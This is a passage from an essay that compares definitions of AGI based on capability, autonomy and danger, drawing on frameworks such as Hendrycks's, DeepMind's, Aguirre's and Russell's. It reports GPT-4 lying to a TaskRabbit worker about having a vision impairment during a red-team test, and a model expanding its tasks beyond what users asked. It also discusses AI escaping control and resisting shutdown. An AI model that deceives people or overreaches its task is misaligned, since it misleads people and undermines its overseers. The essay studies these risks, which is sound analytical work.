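They also consider danger, but they attach risks to levels of autonomy, so the risks depend on how a capable system is used. Import AI (2023), a newsletter on AI research, identified two large risks at the top of the scale: misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and concentration of power.

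### Lists of mental abilities

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a definition of AGI that requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of test results and which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and scored two OpenAI models.

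| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve an integral | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
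| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms match | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy a passage against the clock | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A system counts as an AGI when it scores 100%. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives no score for any later model, so the 57% score dates from 2025 and does not measure current systems.

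The total can mislead, as its designers acknowledge. A system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and its users would have to explain their work to it again every day. Users often hide this weakness by pasting in large amounts of text at the start of each session. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, but an average lets high scores make up for a low one. If the total were instead ten times the lowest score, GPT-5 would get zero. The designers recommend reporting the ten scores separately.

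Google DeepMind published another list in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026). The paper names eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It adds two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Testers give a system tasks it hasn't seen before, and give the same tasks under the same conditions to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's profile shows what share of those adults it outperforms on each faculty. A system below the human median on any faculty is likely to struggle with some ordinary work, while one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

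The two lists overlap only partly. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the marks, whereas Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list of ten because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Without speed, GPT-5's score on the Hendrycks list would rise from 57% to 60%.

François Chollet, in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to measuring skill alone, because developers can produce skill with enough training data or build it in by hand. He defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were. If one program learns to play a card game well in ten rounds and another needs ten million, the first is more intelligent, even if they end up playing equally well. Legg and Hutter partly agree, since an agent that learns quickly collects more reward,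 but they don't penalize an agent for using a lot of computing power.

### The argument for leaving autonomy and danger out

One reason to define AGI by capability is that people can test capability. Morris and colleagues argue that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and more important for judging its effects. Legg and Hutter also define intelligence without regard to how a machine works. They would call even an enormous table of ready-made answers intelligent if it could succeed in a wide range of environments.

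Companies sometimes train models on material very like the test, which raises the score without improving the ability. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private questions and independent auditors. Testing also has a theoretical limit. Majumdar (2026) proves in *The Relativity of AGI* that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. A capability test still gives evidence about a sample of tasks, as a driving test does. Programmers similarly find and fix endless loops, even though no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop.

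A more ambitious claim is that general capability explains performance across many tasks, much as temperature explains the behaviour of many gases. If that were right, a capability definition would do well on Carnap's test of fruitfulness. The evidence from people is encouraging, as Legg and Hutter point out that standard intelligence tests give stable results and predict success at school. For machines, a capability profile can explain particular failures, such as those caused by missing long-term memory. But Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still need to show how their ten faculties relate to performance in real work.

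Even in humans, doing well on many mental tests may not have a single underlying cause. Psychologists infer such a cause, the g factor, because people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) recounts a long-standing objection that other arrangements of causes would produce the same pattern. One could still use "general capability" as shorthand for doing well on many tasks, but it would then summarise a machine's performance without explaining it.

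The argument most relevant to danger is that researchers should investigate whether AGI is dangerous rather than settle the question by definition. Morris and colleagues mention speculation that AGI systems might deceive people, outwit them or accumulate resources. If AGI means a system with certain capabilities, researchers can build one, or something close to one, and look for these behaviours. If some AGIs behave this way and others don't, researchers can try to discover why. If a system had to be dangerous to count as an AGI, the definition would exclude safe systems from the comparison before anyone had studied them.

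Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who criticize much writing about AGI, offer a principle that supports defining AGI by capability alone. They suggest that it is bad practice to settle open empirical questions by definition. Their example is whether a machine must think as humans do to perform as they do, but the principle applies equally well to danger.

If AGI is defined by capability alone, how far its danger remains an open question depends on how high the standard is set. A well-educated adult usually can't design a pathogen, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Pandemic AI", for a system that can engineer and produce one capable of causing a pandemic. They say such a system could arrive before or after AGI. A superhuman system on DeepMind's grid, however, would surpass every human at most intellectual tasks, almost certainly including some harmful ones, so its hazard is close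 to a consequence of the definition. People could still investigate its risk, which depends on what the system tends to do and who can use it.

### Agency inside the capability measures

Legg and Hutter's formula makes sense only for something that pursues rewards. They considered whether an agent with no objective could be intelligent, and replied that such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. This looks like a requirement for autonomy, so someone who wants autonomy in the definition might claim it as a concession.

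It is a small one, because under the formula any rule for choosing the next output, given everything that has happened so far, counts as an agent. A language model that only answers questions qualifies, with the question as its observation and the answer as its action. The model doesn't have to want anything, and whoever designs the environment sets the goal by deciding what to reward. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe this as the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis.

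Propensity is a greater problem for the formula than autonomy is. The formula measures what an agent does, which depends on what the agent tends to do as well as what it can do. A grandmaster who deliberately loses every game scores no higher than a beginner. Legg and Hutter touch on this when they call a machine that acts at random the least intelligent agent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". A brilliant system that ignored rewards would also score close to zero. Measuring capability requires some way to draw out the best a system can do, and the formula doesn't provide one.

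A high score also requires skills that people associate with acting independently, such as planning. Planning helps even in a simple environment like the playground slide, one of Legg and Hutter's examples. Resting at the bottom gives the agent a small reward each turn. Climbing gives no reward, but on the next turn the agent slides down and receives sixteen times the reward for resting. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will stay at the bottom unless it climbs by accident.

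The same skills appear in the newer definitions. Burnell and colleagues list setting and maintaining goals among the executive functions. These skills also matter in ARC-AGI-3, where the system has to discover the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that real tasks require agents to handle novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt, and the test concentrates on these abilities.

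A definition based on capability alone can still include some dangerous abilities. Burnell and colleagues list deception and persuasion among the social skills, and note that either could be harmful depending on the context. A model that couldn't mislead anyone would therefore score lower, and might fall short of AGI for that reason. Supporters of the capability view can answer that most humans have this ability, and that a model could have it and never use it. Burnell and colleagues treat a system's appetite for risk and its alignment with human values as propensities, which they say testers should study separately. That answer seems right to me as far as the definition goes, but an AGI defined this way could still have dangerous abilities.

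Executive functions and social cognition are among the abilities that researchers are least able to test. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing, including these two.

A capability definition can require that a system be capable of a good deal of agency without requiring the system to exercise it. Supporters of such a definition would do better to say this than to claim that agency has no place in it.

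### Values in the choice of tasks and people

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that no definition of AGI is neutral, because each one reflects a view about which abilities matter. Morris and colleagues don't require physical skills, for instance, so a machine could be an AGI without being able to cook a meal or dress a wound. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see this as a preference for mental over physical work. They also ask why intelligence should include skill at reaching goals but not the ability to judge which goals are worth reaching. A machine with that ability might object to its instructions, and whether people should want such a machine is a question of values.

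Definitions also differ in which people they compare a system with. Morris and colleagues use adults who have the relevant skill, while Burnell and colleagues use a cross-section of adults with a secondary education. A model that translates Portuguese poetry better than 95% of the general population might do worse than most people who translate it for a living. Majumdar calls "human-level" a sociological comparison for this kind of reason, and argues that nobody can say whether a system is general without specifying the tasks, how much each counts, the measure of success and the resources allowed. Even a small change in how much each task counts can determine whether a system passes. If the pass mark is 90% and a system scores 90.5%, moving one percentage point of weight from tasks it always completes to tasks it always fails lowers its score to 89.5%.

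Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid choosing which environments to include and how to weight them by including every computable environment and giving simpler ones more weight. But favoring simple environments is still a choice, and a strange one for people who mainly want to know whether a machine can do their job.

Concern about harm can also influence the choice. Morris and colleagues discuss a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. They object partly because aiming only at profit could introduce alignment risks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that reducing those risks is an unstated aim of Morris and colleagues' framework, and they doubt that the best standard for assessing risk would also be the best for measuring progress.

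The capability view is still defensible, but its supporters can't claim to be neutral. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want people to state and debate the values in a definition, much as Alexandrova recommends for measures of well-being, and they don't regard the presence of those values as a defect. Adding autonomy or danger to the definition doesn't avoid value judgments either. Someone who does so still has to decide which tasks count and whom to compare the machine with, and must also judge how much independence or harm is enough.

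### The four test systems under a capability definition

The protein-design tool is not an AGI under any of these definitions. It might be superhuman at its one task, but it would score very low on Legg and Hutter's formula for the same reason as Deep Blue. Its ability to produce toxins doesn't affect whether it is an AGI, so anyone worried about them needs a different category. The robotic lawn mower isn't an AGI either. It works all day without supervision, but it does only one job, which a person with no training could do just as well.

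The language model that only answers questions is harder to classify. It performs at an expert level in most fields, so it is probably an expert AGI on DeepMind's grid despite its lack of independence, as long as it can also learn new skills. It falls short of Hendrycks and colleagues' definition if it doesn't remember anything from one day to the next. They would not disqualify it for being passive, since their example of planning is a travel itinerary, which a model can write as an answer.

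The same model could get a different result with tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any tools built into it, and their list of abilities includes operating a computer, which the model can do only with tools. They admit that this is odd, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. If capability means what a system can do when properly equipped, the model should get the same verdict with or without tools, because the operator could supply them in an afternoon. The equipment needs some limit, or the protein tool would become an AGI as soon as someone connected it to a language model. A reasonable limit is to allow general tools such as a browser, but not a second AI system that does the thinking.

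If AGI is defined by capability alone, a model that sits idle until someone asks it a question is as much an AGI as a copy that has been running a project unattended for a week. People who favor this definition think that is correct, since the two can do the same things. People who want autonomy in the definition find this implication the hardest to accept.

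## The case for making autonomy part of the definition

OpenAI's charter requires an AGI to be "highly autonomous" and better than humans at most economically valuable work. On the most natural reading, a copy of a model that has been running a project unattended for a week might be an AGI, but the same model sitting idle isn't.

Aguilera Briones found that OpenAI's charter gives no way to check for autonomy, yet one of OpenAI's promises depends on whether a system has it. OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project with suitable values comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Suppose such a rival is about to finish a model that answers every question better than any expert but does nothing unasked. OpenAI could say that the model isn't AGI and keep competing.

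OpenAI hasn't kept to this wording either. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention autonomy.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) matches the letters of "AGI" to three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). A "full" AGI has all three at or above the level of the best humans. Aguirre says no human meets this standard, and compares it to the combined intelligence of a large group of leading experts. A system that does most tasks at expert level, with "significant but limited autonomy", is only a partial AGI.

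Aguirre cares most about the combination of high capability, generality and autonomy. As Aguirre saw it in early 2025, an existing system might be highly capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous within a limited job. People have all three properties, which is why they are so effective and why a machine with all three could replace them outright.

The two reasons for requiring autonomy need separate arguments. The first reason is that intelligence is incomplete without autonomy, and the second is that autonomy makes a capable system hard to control.

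### Is intelligence incomplete without self-directed action?

In *The Start Button Problem* (2025), Vincenzo Calderonio reviewed five definitions from the research literature and found two recurring requirements, generality and agency. Agency here means the ability to act on one's surroundings in pursuit of goals. But the definitions require very different amounts of it. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, even a language model that only answers questions is an agent. Roli and colleagues, whom Calderonio also quotes, wrote in 2022 that a truly general AI would have to "identify and refine its goals autonomously, without human intervention". A model that only answers questions doesn't meet that requirement, so the agreement Calderonio found is fairly weak.

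_What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?_ (Bennett, 2025) gives a better reason to think that intelligence needs autonomy. Bennett defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources, and an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Scientists have to set priorities, plan and carry out useful experiments, and learn what causes what. They also have to decide when to stop exploring and use what they know. Bennett thinks this takes autonomy, agency and motives.

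Suppose someone's houseplants die in weeks when the owner both waters them more and leaves the window open. Nobody can work out from these records alone whether the water or the cold air is to blame. To find out, someone has to change one and leave the other alone. A system that never intervenes in the world can't learn in this way.

It could, however, do the reasoning and tell the owner to keep the window shut and go on watering. A system also doesn't need to choose its own question to discover something new. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its model GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which mathematicians had posed long before. Choosing worthwhile questions is another skill, but testers can examine that too, by asking a model what a laboratory should study next. Motives are harder to test for, and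 Bennett doesn't show that a system without them would do worse science.

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, reject the requirement. In a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, they argued that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, who described the comment for their university, reports that they looked for breadth across subjects and depth within them. They considered three tiers of evidence: ordinary conversation, expert performance, such as winning gold medals at academic olympiads, and revolutionary discoveries. They judged that the leading models had reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third.

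They also said that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or a body. On the last point, they noted that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought less of his intelligence. Johnson reports their view that growing autonomy doesn't contribute to an AI system's intelligence, though it does make responsible design and shared governance urgent.

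The Hawking example is better evidence that intelligence doesn't require an able body than that it doesn't require autonomy, since Hawking chose his own problems. A closer case is a consultant who answers every question brilliantly but never starts a project, whom we would still call intelligent. But even the consultant makes personal decisions, so human life doesn't offer a clean example of high intelligence without autonomy, though this doesn't show that a machine couldn't be one.

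*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the comment, objects that the four academics slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". Being on duty doesn't make anyone a better swimmer, but the people who run a beach still need a word for strong swimmers who are on duty. Similarly, autonomy might add nothing to a machine's intelligence and still belong in the definition of AGI, if people need the term for something other than measuring intelligence.

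Requiring agency can also make the term useless. Calderonio imagines an automated car factory that does nothing until a person presses a start button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. Calderonio argues that even this isn't an action by the factory, because its program and the person's input set the whole process off. The same would be true of a factory that could make any object. People respond to triggers too, but someone whose alarm clock goes off can stay in bed. Calderonio concludes that today's AI systems have generality but lack agency.

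If AGI required agency in this sense, no system built like today's could qualify, whatever it did. A program that has run a company since someone started it ten years ago would have no more agency than a pocket calculator. This may be right as a theory of action, but as part of a definition of AGI it would put every existing system in the same class, regardless of how they differ.

### Does autonomy make a system hard to control?

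The argument from control doesn't depend on what intelligence is. If a person must approve each step, they can see what a system is about to do and stop it. Without those approvals, a mistake can lead to a long series of actions before anyone notices. Capability and generality make this worse. A robotic lawn mower works unsupervised, but it can't do much to prevent its owner from switching it off. A system that can overcome many kinds of obstacle may also be able to overcome an attempt to stop it.

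Aguirre argues that passive systems tend to be more predictable, whereas a superhuman general system would have goals and abilities beyond our own. Aguirre thinks people couldn't control something they could neither understand nor predict. This claim is too strong if applied to autonomy alone, because Aguirre also discusses autonomous agents that remain obedient, and calls them unusual but very useful. Autonomy makes control harder, but how much harder depends on what the system tends to do.

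A milder version of the problem already exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, as excellent at very hard problems but poor at working out what its user wanted, and prone to "mission creep", or expanding the task. A user who checks each step can catch this early, but one who comes back after a week may find that the model has spent it on work nobody asked for. Mowshowitz is a commentator summarising users' experience, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

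Aguirre wants developers to be strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, so they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. Exemptions would encourage companies to build more limited systems, which Aguirre calls "Tool AI". A term for the combination would be useful for such a policy.

Calderonio seems to reply that people keep control because they decide whether to press the button. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon is still to blame if it kills the wrong person. But this shows only that the commander is responsible, and a person can be fully responsible for starting something they can no longer control. In Calderonio's own example, the factory can't stop until it has finished the car or failed.

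A more serious difficulty is that only some of the dangers depend on autonomy. A model that only answers questions could help someone make a weapon. Several of Aguirre's own fears, including the concentration of power in a few companies, would remain even if AI reliably did what its owners wanted. Dangerous capabilities might also come before the agents that Aguirre worries about. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Eric Drexler argued that agents able to modify themselves extensively would probably emerge in a world that already had superintelligent general capabilities. Those capabilities would bring new risks. If the definition of AGI required autonomy, people could truthfully say at that stage that AGI hadn't arrived.

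The argument also doesn't show that "AGI" has to be the term that marks autonomy. Danks, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, is concerned about systems that can "dramatically impact the world without being mediated through a human", yet he and his co-authors don't count autonomy as part of general intelligence. They can call such systems "autonomous AGI", which works just as well unless people tend to drop the word "autonomous".

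### Autonomy depends on more than the model

Autonomy also depends on tools, permissions and the surrounding software, which makes it hard to say whether a given model is autonomous. Calderonio illustrates this difficulty with an early test of GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, gave the model a cloud server, a browser and the ability to run code, and set it the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. When GPT-4 needed to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, the testers suggested that it hire a person through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. After another prompt to reason about its answer, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

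GPT-4 invented the excuse, but the testers supplied the goal, the tools and some well-timed hints. The model alone had little autonomy. If "the system" also includes the server and the software, it had more, but still less than it seems to have when people tell the story without the hints.

Bennett states the general problem with the formula f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment, including the people in it, which determines whether that behaviour succeeds. Changing f₂ or f₃ can change the result even if f₁ stays the same. Bennett concludes that it is pointless to make claims about the whole based on the software alone.

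A model's set-up can greatly affect its score on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The standard set-up lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, while the adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and reached 100% only with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. Faisal (2026) also reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model reached 100% only with the adapted set-up.

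| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, best result at any effort | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI found the reason for the gap when it investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in ChatGPT, the score almost tripled.

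According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair. It now publishes both scores, one to compare models under identical, minimal conditions and the other to show how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed under the minimal conditions.

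These scores measure interactive problem-solving, not autonomy. A model earns a high score by completing levels in few moves compared with people. It has to work out the goal, but the designers set that goal, and a person chose the games and started the run. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in one set-up and 100% in the other because the software was different, but nobody directed its moves in either, so it had roughly the same autonomy in both.

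If memory settings alone can change a score by 30 percentage points, capability depends on a model's set-up, as autonomy does. That dependence is therefore not a sufficient reason to exclude autonomy from a definition that includes capability.

Measuring autonomy still differs from measuring capability. When testers measure capability, they can look for the set-up that brings out the model's best performance. But an operator who makes a model ask before spending money is deciding how much autonomy it should have, not failing to bring out its best performance. A test that removed this restriction would not measure the system the operator runs.

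### Autonomy that a system could easily be given

People who want autonomy in the definition can reply that a model should count as autonomous if an operator could easily set it to work alone. Petrol in a sealed can is likewise called flammable, because a spark is easy to come by. Morris and colleagues already judge capability by what a system could do, whether or not it has been deployed, though they put autonomy on a separate scale. Some of Aguirre's wording also fits this reading, such as the description of full AGI as a system "capable of autonomously performing" nearly all human intellectual tasks.

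"Easily" needs a limit, such as what a competent programmer could do in a day with widely available tools and without retraining the model. Testers would then give the model those tools and a long project and see how far it got. A success would settle the question, but a failure might be the fault of the software rather than the model. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed much worse at puzzle games than it was until OpenAI changed the two settings. A model that failed the test in March could pass in July because someone had written a better program to run it.

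This reading suits the argument about intelligence well, because scientists keep their abilities while they sleep. It suits the argument about control only in part. Potential autonomy is a reasonable concern, since a careless customer or a thief could remove a restriction. But a company that kept its model under close supervision would get no credit for it, and Aguirre wants to reward companies for building systems that people can control. A definition can both guard against potential autonomy and reward control only if the restrictions are hard to remove. A company might earn an exemption by building a model that can't sustain a long project, but not by switching off a setting that any user could switch back on. Aguirre's Tool AI seems to need these stronger restrictions, because its definition includes "guaranteed control".

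I think this is the best version of the autonomy requirement, but it gives up much of what made the position distinctive, because the ability to work without direction is itself a capability. The remaining disagreement, which is still worth having, is over whether an AGI must be able to work unaided for long periods. A model that solved every olympiad problem but lost track of any project after a day could have general intelligence by the standards of the *Nature* comment. It would not be an AGI by METR's standards, which require months of work, or under a requirement of potential autonomy.

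### The four test systems under an autonomy requirement

The verdicts depend on which kind of autonomy the definition requires. The table assumes the language model is capable and general enough to qualify in other respects.

| System | AGI must already work without direction | AGI must be easy to make autonomous | AGI must start itself and choose its own goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that only answers questions | No | Yes, if it can sustain a long project | No |
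| Same model as an agent with tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protein-design tool | No | No | No |
| Robotic lawn mower | No | No | No |

If an AGI must already be working without direction, a model becomes one when its operator connects the tools and lets it run unattended, and stops being one when the operator returns and starts approving each step. This is awkward for a theory of intelligence, but less so for a safety inspector, who may want to know which machines are running unattended today.

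Even the agent fails the last requirement. Its operator could tell it to find its own projects, but it would still be acting on an instruction.

The assumption about capability is generous. The model works at expert level in most fields, which would make the agent only a partial AGI on Aguirre's scale. OpenAI's charter might exclude the agent because much economically valuable work is physical, and the charter, unlike DeepMind's grid, doesn't set physical work aside. An agent that can run a company's accounts but can't lay bricks or bathe a patient may not outperform humans at most paid work.

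The lawn mower isn't an AGI because it is narrow, although it may well be autonomous. Calderonio cites Johnson and Verdicchio, who call a machine automated if its whole course is fixed in advance and autonomous if it sets its course as it goes, in response to its surroundings. A mower that steers around a forgotten toy is autonomous in this sense. The protein-design tool could become more autonomous if a programmer set it to produce and rank new designs all night. It would still do only one kind of work, so it wouldn't be an AGI, even if one of the designs was a potent toxin.

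## The case for making danger part of the definition

A tool that can design a potent toxin overnight seems like something people would want a warning about, but it isn't an AGI under a definition based on capability or autonomy. People who want danger in the definition can compare "AGI" with "toadstool", an everyday word for a poisonous fungus. Biologists have little use for the word, but it helps people know what not to eat. If someone redefined "toadstool" by the shape of the cap and the new definition left out the death cap, foragers would be right to reject it, however precise it was.

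If people use "AGI" to decide when to take precautions, a definition that misses dangerous systems doesn't serve that purpose. Like Haslanger's account of gender, this argument starts from what a concept is for. Definitions based on capability could well miss such systems. A model with no memory from one day to the next would fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test, but in a single afternoon it might still be able to guide someone through making a pathogen. Critch and Krueger (2020) argue in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that AI could conceivably cause human extinction without ever reaching human-level or fully general intelligence.

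Few people have worked out a danger-based definition of "AGI" itself. The most careful attempts define other terms, and some bills define superintelligence this way. These definitions still show what a danger-based definition of AGI could look like.

### Effects, dangerous abilities and loss of control

Someone could define an AI system by how much it changes the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky was helping Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, decide what to work on, so the size of the effect mattered more than any resemblance to a human mind. Open Philanthropy later published a note stressing that it meant an extremely large change.

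Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- It can do everything human scientists would need to do, unaided, to develop a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or earned over half the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

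A system could qualify as transformative without being an AGI, for example by speeding up one important science. It could also qualify without harming anyone, because the definition does not include harm. AI that ended poverty and most diseases might be as transformative as AI that ended civilisation. A definition based on danger would also have to require that the transition be a disaster.

Even then, it would make a poor warning, because nobody can confirm that AI has caused a new industrial revolution until it is well under way. The condition about jobs can be checked earlier, but only because it is a test of AI's capabilities.

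A definition based on dangerous capabilities can apply before any harm happens. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include enabling a non-expert to make a new biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception.

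Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" deliberately, because developers can't reliably predict which models will have dangerous abilities, and some precautions have to start before anyone knows. They suggested treating the next generation of leading models as potentially dangerous, and perhaps identifying them at first by the computing power used in training. They also admitted that their definition was too imprecise to use in regulation.

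Later writers have often left danger out of the definition of frontier AI. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) uses the term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability, although its subject is risk. One likely reason is that capability is easier to test than danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives this as a reason to use capability in regulation.

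Critch and Krueger call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if everyone agreed to try. Prepotent AI is therefore the subset of transformative AI whose effects people could not stop.

They describe several ways AI might become prepotent. It might do science and engineering better than the world's leading experts combined, copy itself and use up resources too fast for people to intervene, or persuade nations to hand over control of their resources. None of these requires human-level ability at everything. A virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself because it only has to beat the immune system.

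A prepotent system isn't harmful by definition, since Critch and Krueger call it misaligned only if humans couldn't survive its deployment. They leave open how likely that is, but they expect that a prepotent system built without great care would probably kill everyone. People need air, water, food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work under the sea or on Mars, so many changes that wouldn't affect a machine would kill people.

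### Russell's proposal to define AI as beneficial

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that being safe and good for people should be part of what AI researchers mean by AI. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of conference slides, Russell (2017) asks whether researchers can change how they define their field. He compares them to civil engineers, who can say "I design bridges" without needing to add "that don't fall down".

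Russell complains that the field of AI studies how machines can achieve objectives but assumes that someone else will supply the right ones. In *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines a household robot that cooks the family cat because it doesn't know that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. A more capable robot with the same objective would do the same harm sooner.

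Russell's alternative is a machine that aims only to satisfy human values but is unsure what they are. This uncertainty gives it a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits, and the owner knows which is true and switches it off in the bad case, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch working. The result depends on the owner judging well, and Russell acknowledges that people are often irrational and that proofs of benefit exist only for simple cases.

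The bridge comparison supports changing what the field aims at, which is how Russell describes the proposal, but it doesn't support a test for individual systems. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940, and people still call it a bridge. If a machine had to be beneficial to count as AI, one that escaped and did terrible damage wouldn't count, and a law about AI might not apply to it. Engineers can make safety central to their profession without making it part of the definition of a bridge, and AI researchers can make it central to theirs under any definition of AGI.

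### How the cost of mistakes can set a threshold

A better argument for including danger comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need stronger evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

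Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed that this risk also affects how scientists classify what they see. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats they had fed dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years. Pathologists re-examined the rat liver slides in 1980 for America's environmental regulator and in 1990 for the paper industry. Each examination gave a different count of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on how to classify some slides, so they voted.

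Douglas argues that pathologists studying dioxin should weigh the consequences of error when they classify borderline slides. If they count every borderline slide as harmless, they will miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. If they count every one as cancer, dioxin will look worse than it is, and factories may pay for needless controls. People who classify AI systems face a similar choice.

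We can turn this into a rule. Let p be the probability that a system is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a dangerous system. If correct decisions cost nothing, flagging the system has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × M. Flagging is cheaper when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as:

p > F / (F + M)

A system should be flagged when the probability that it is dangerous exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If a miss is only 4 times as harmful, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

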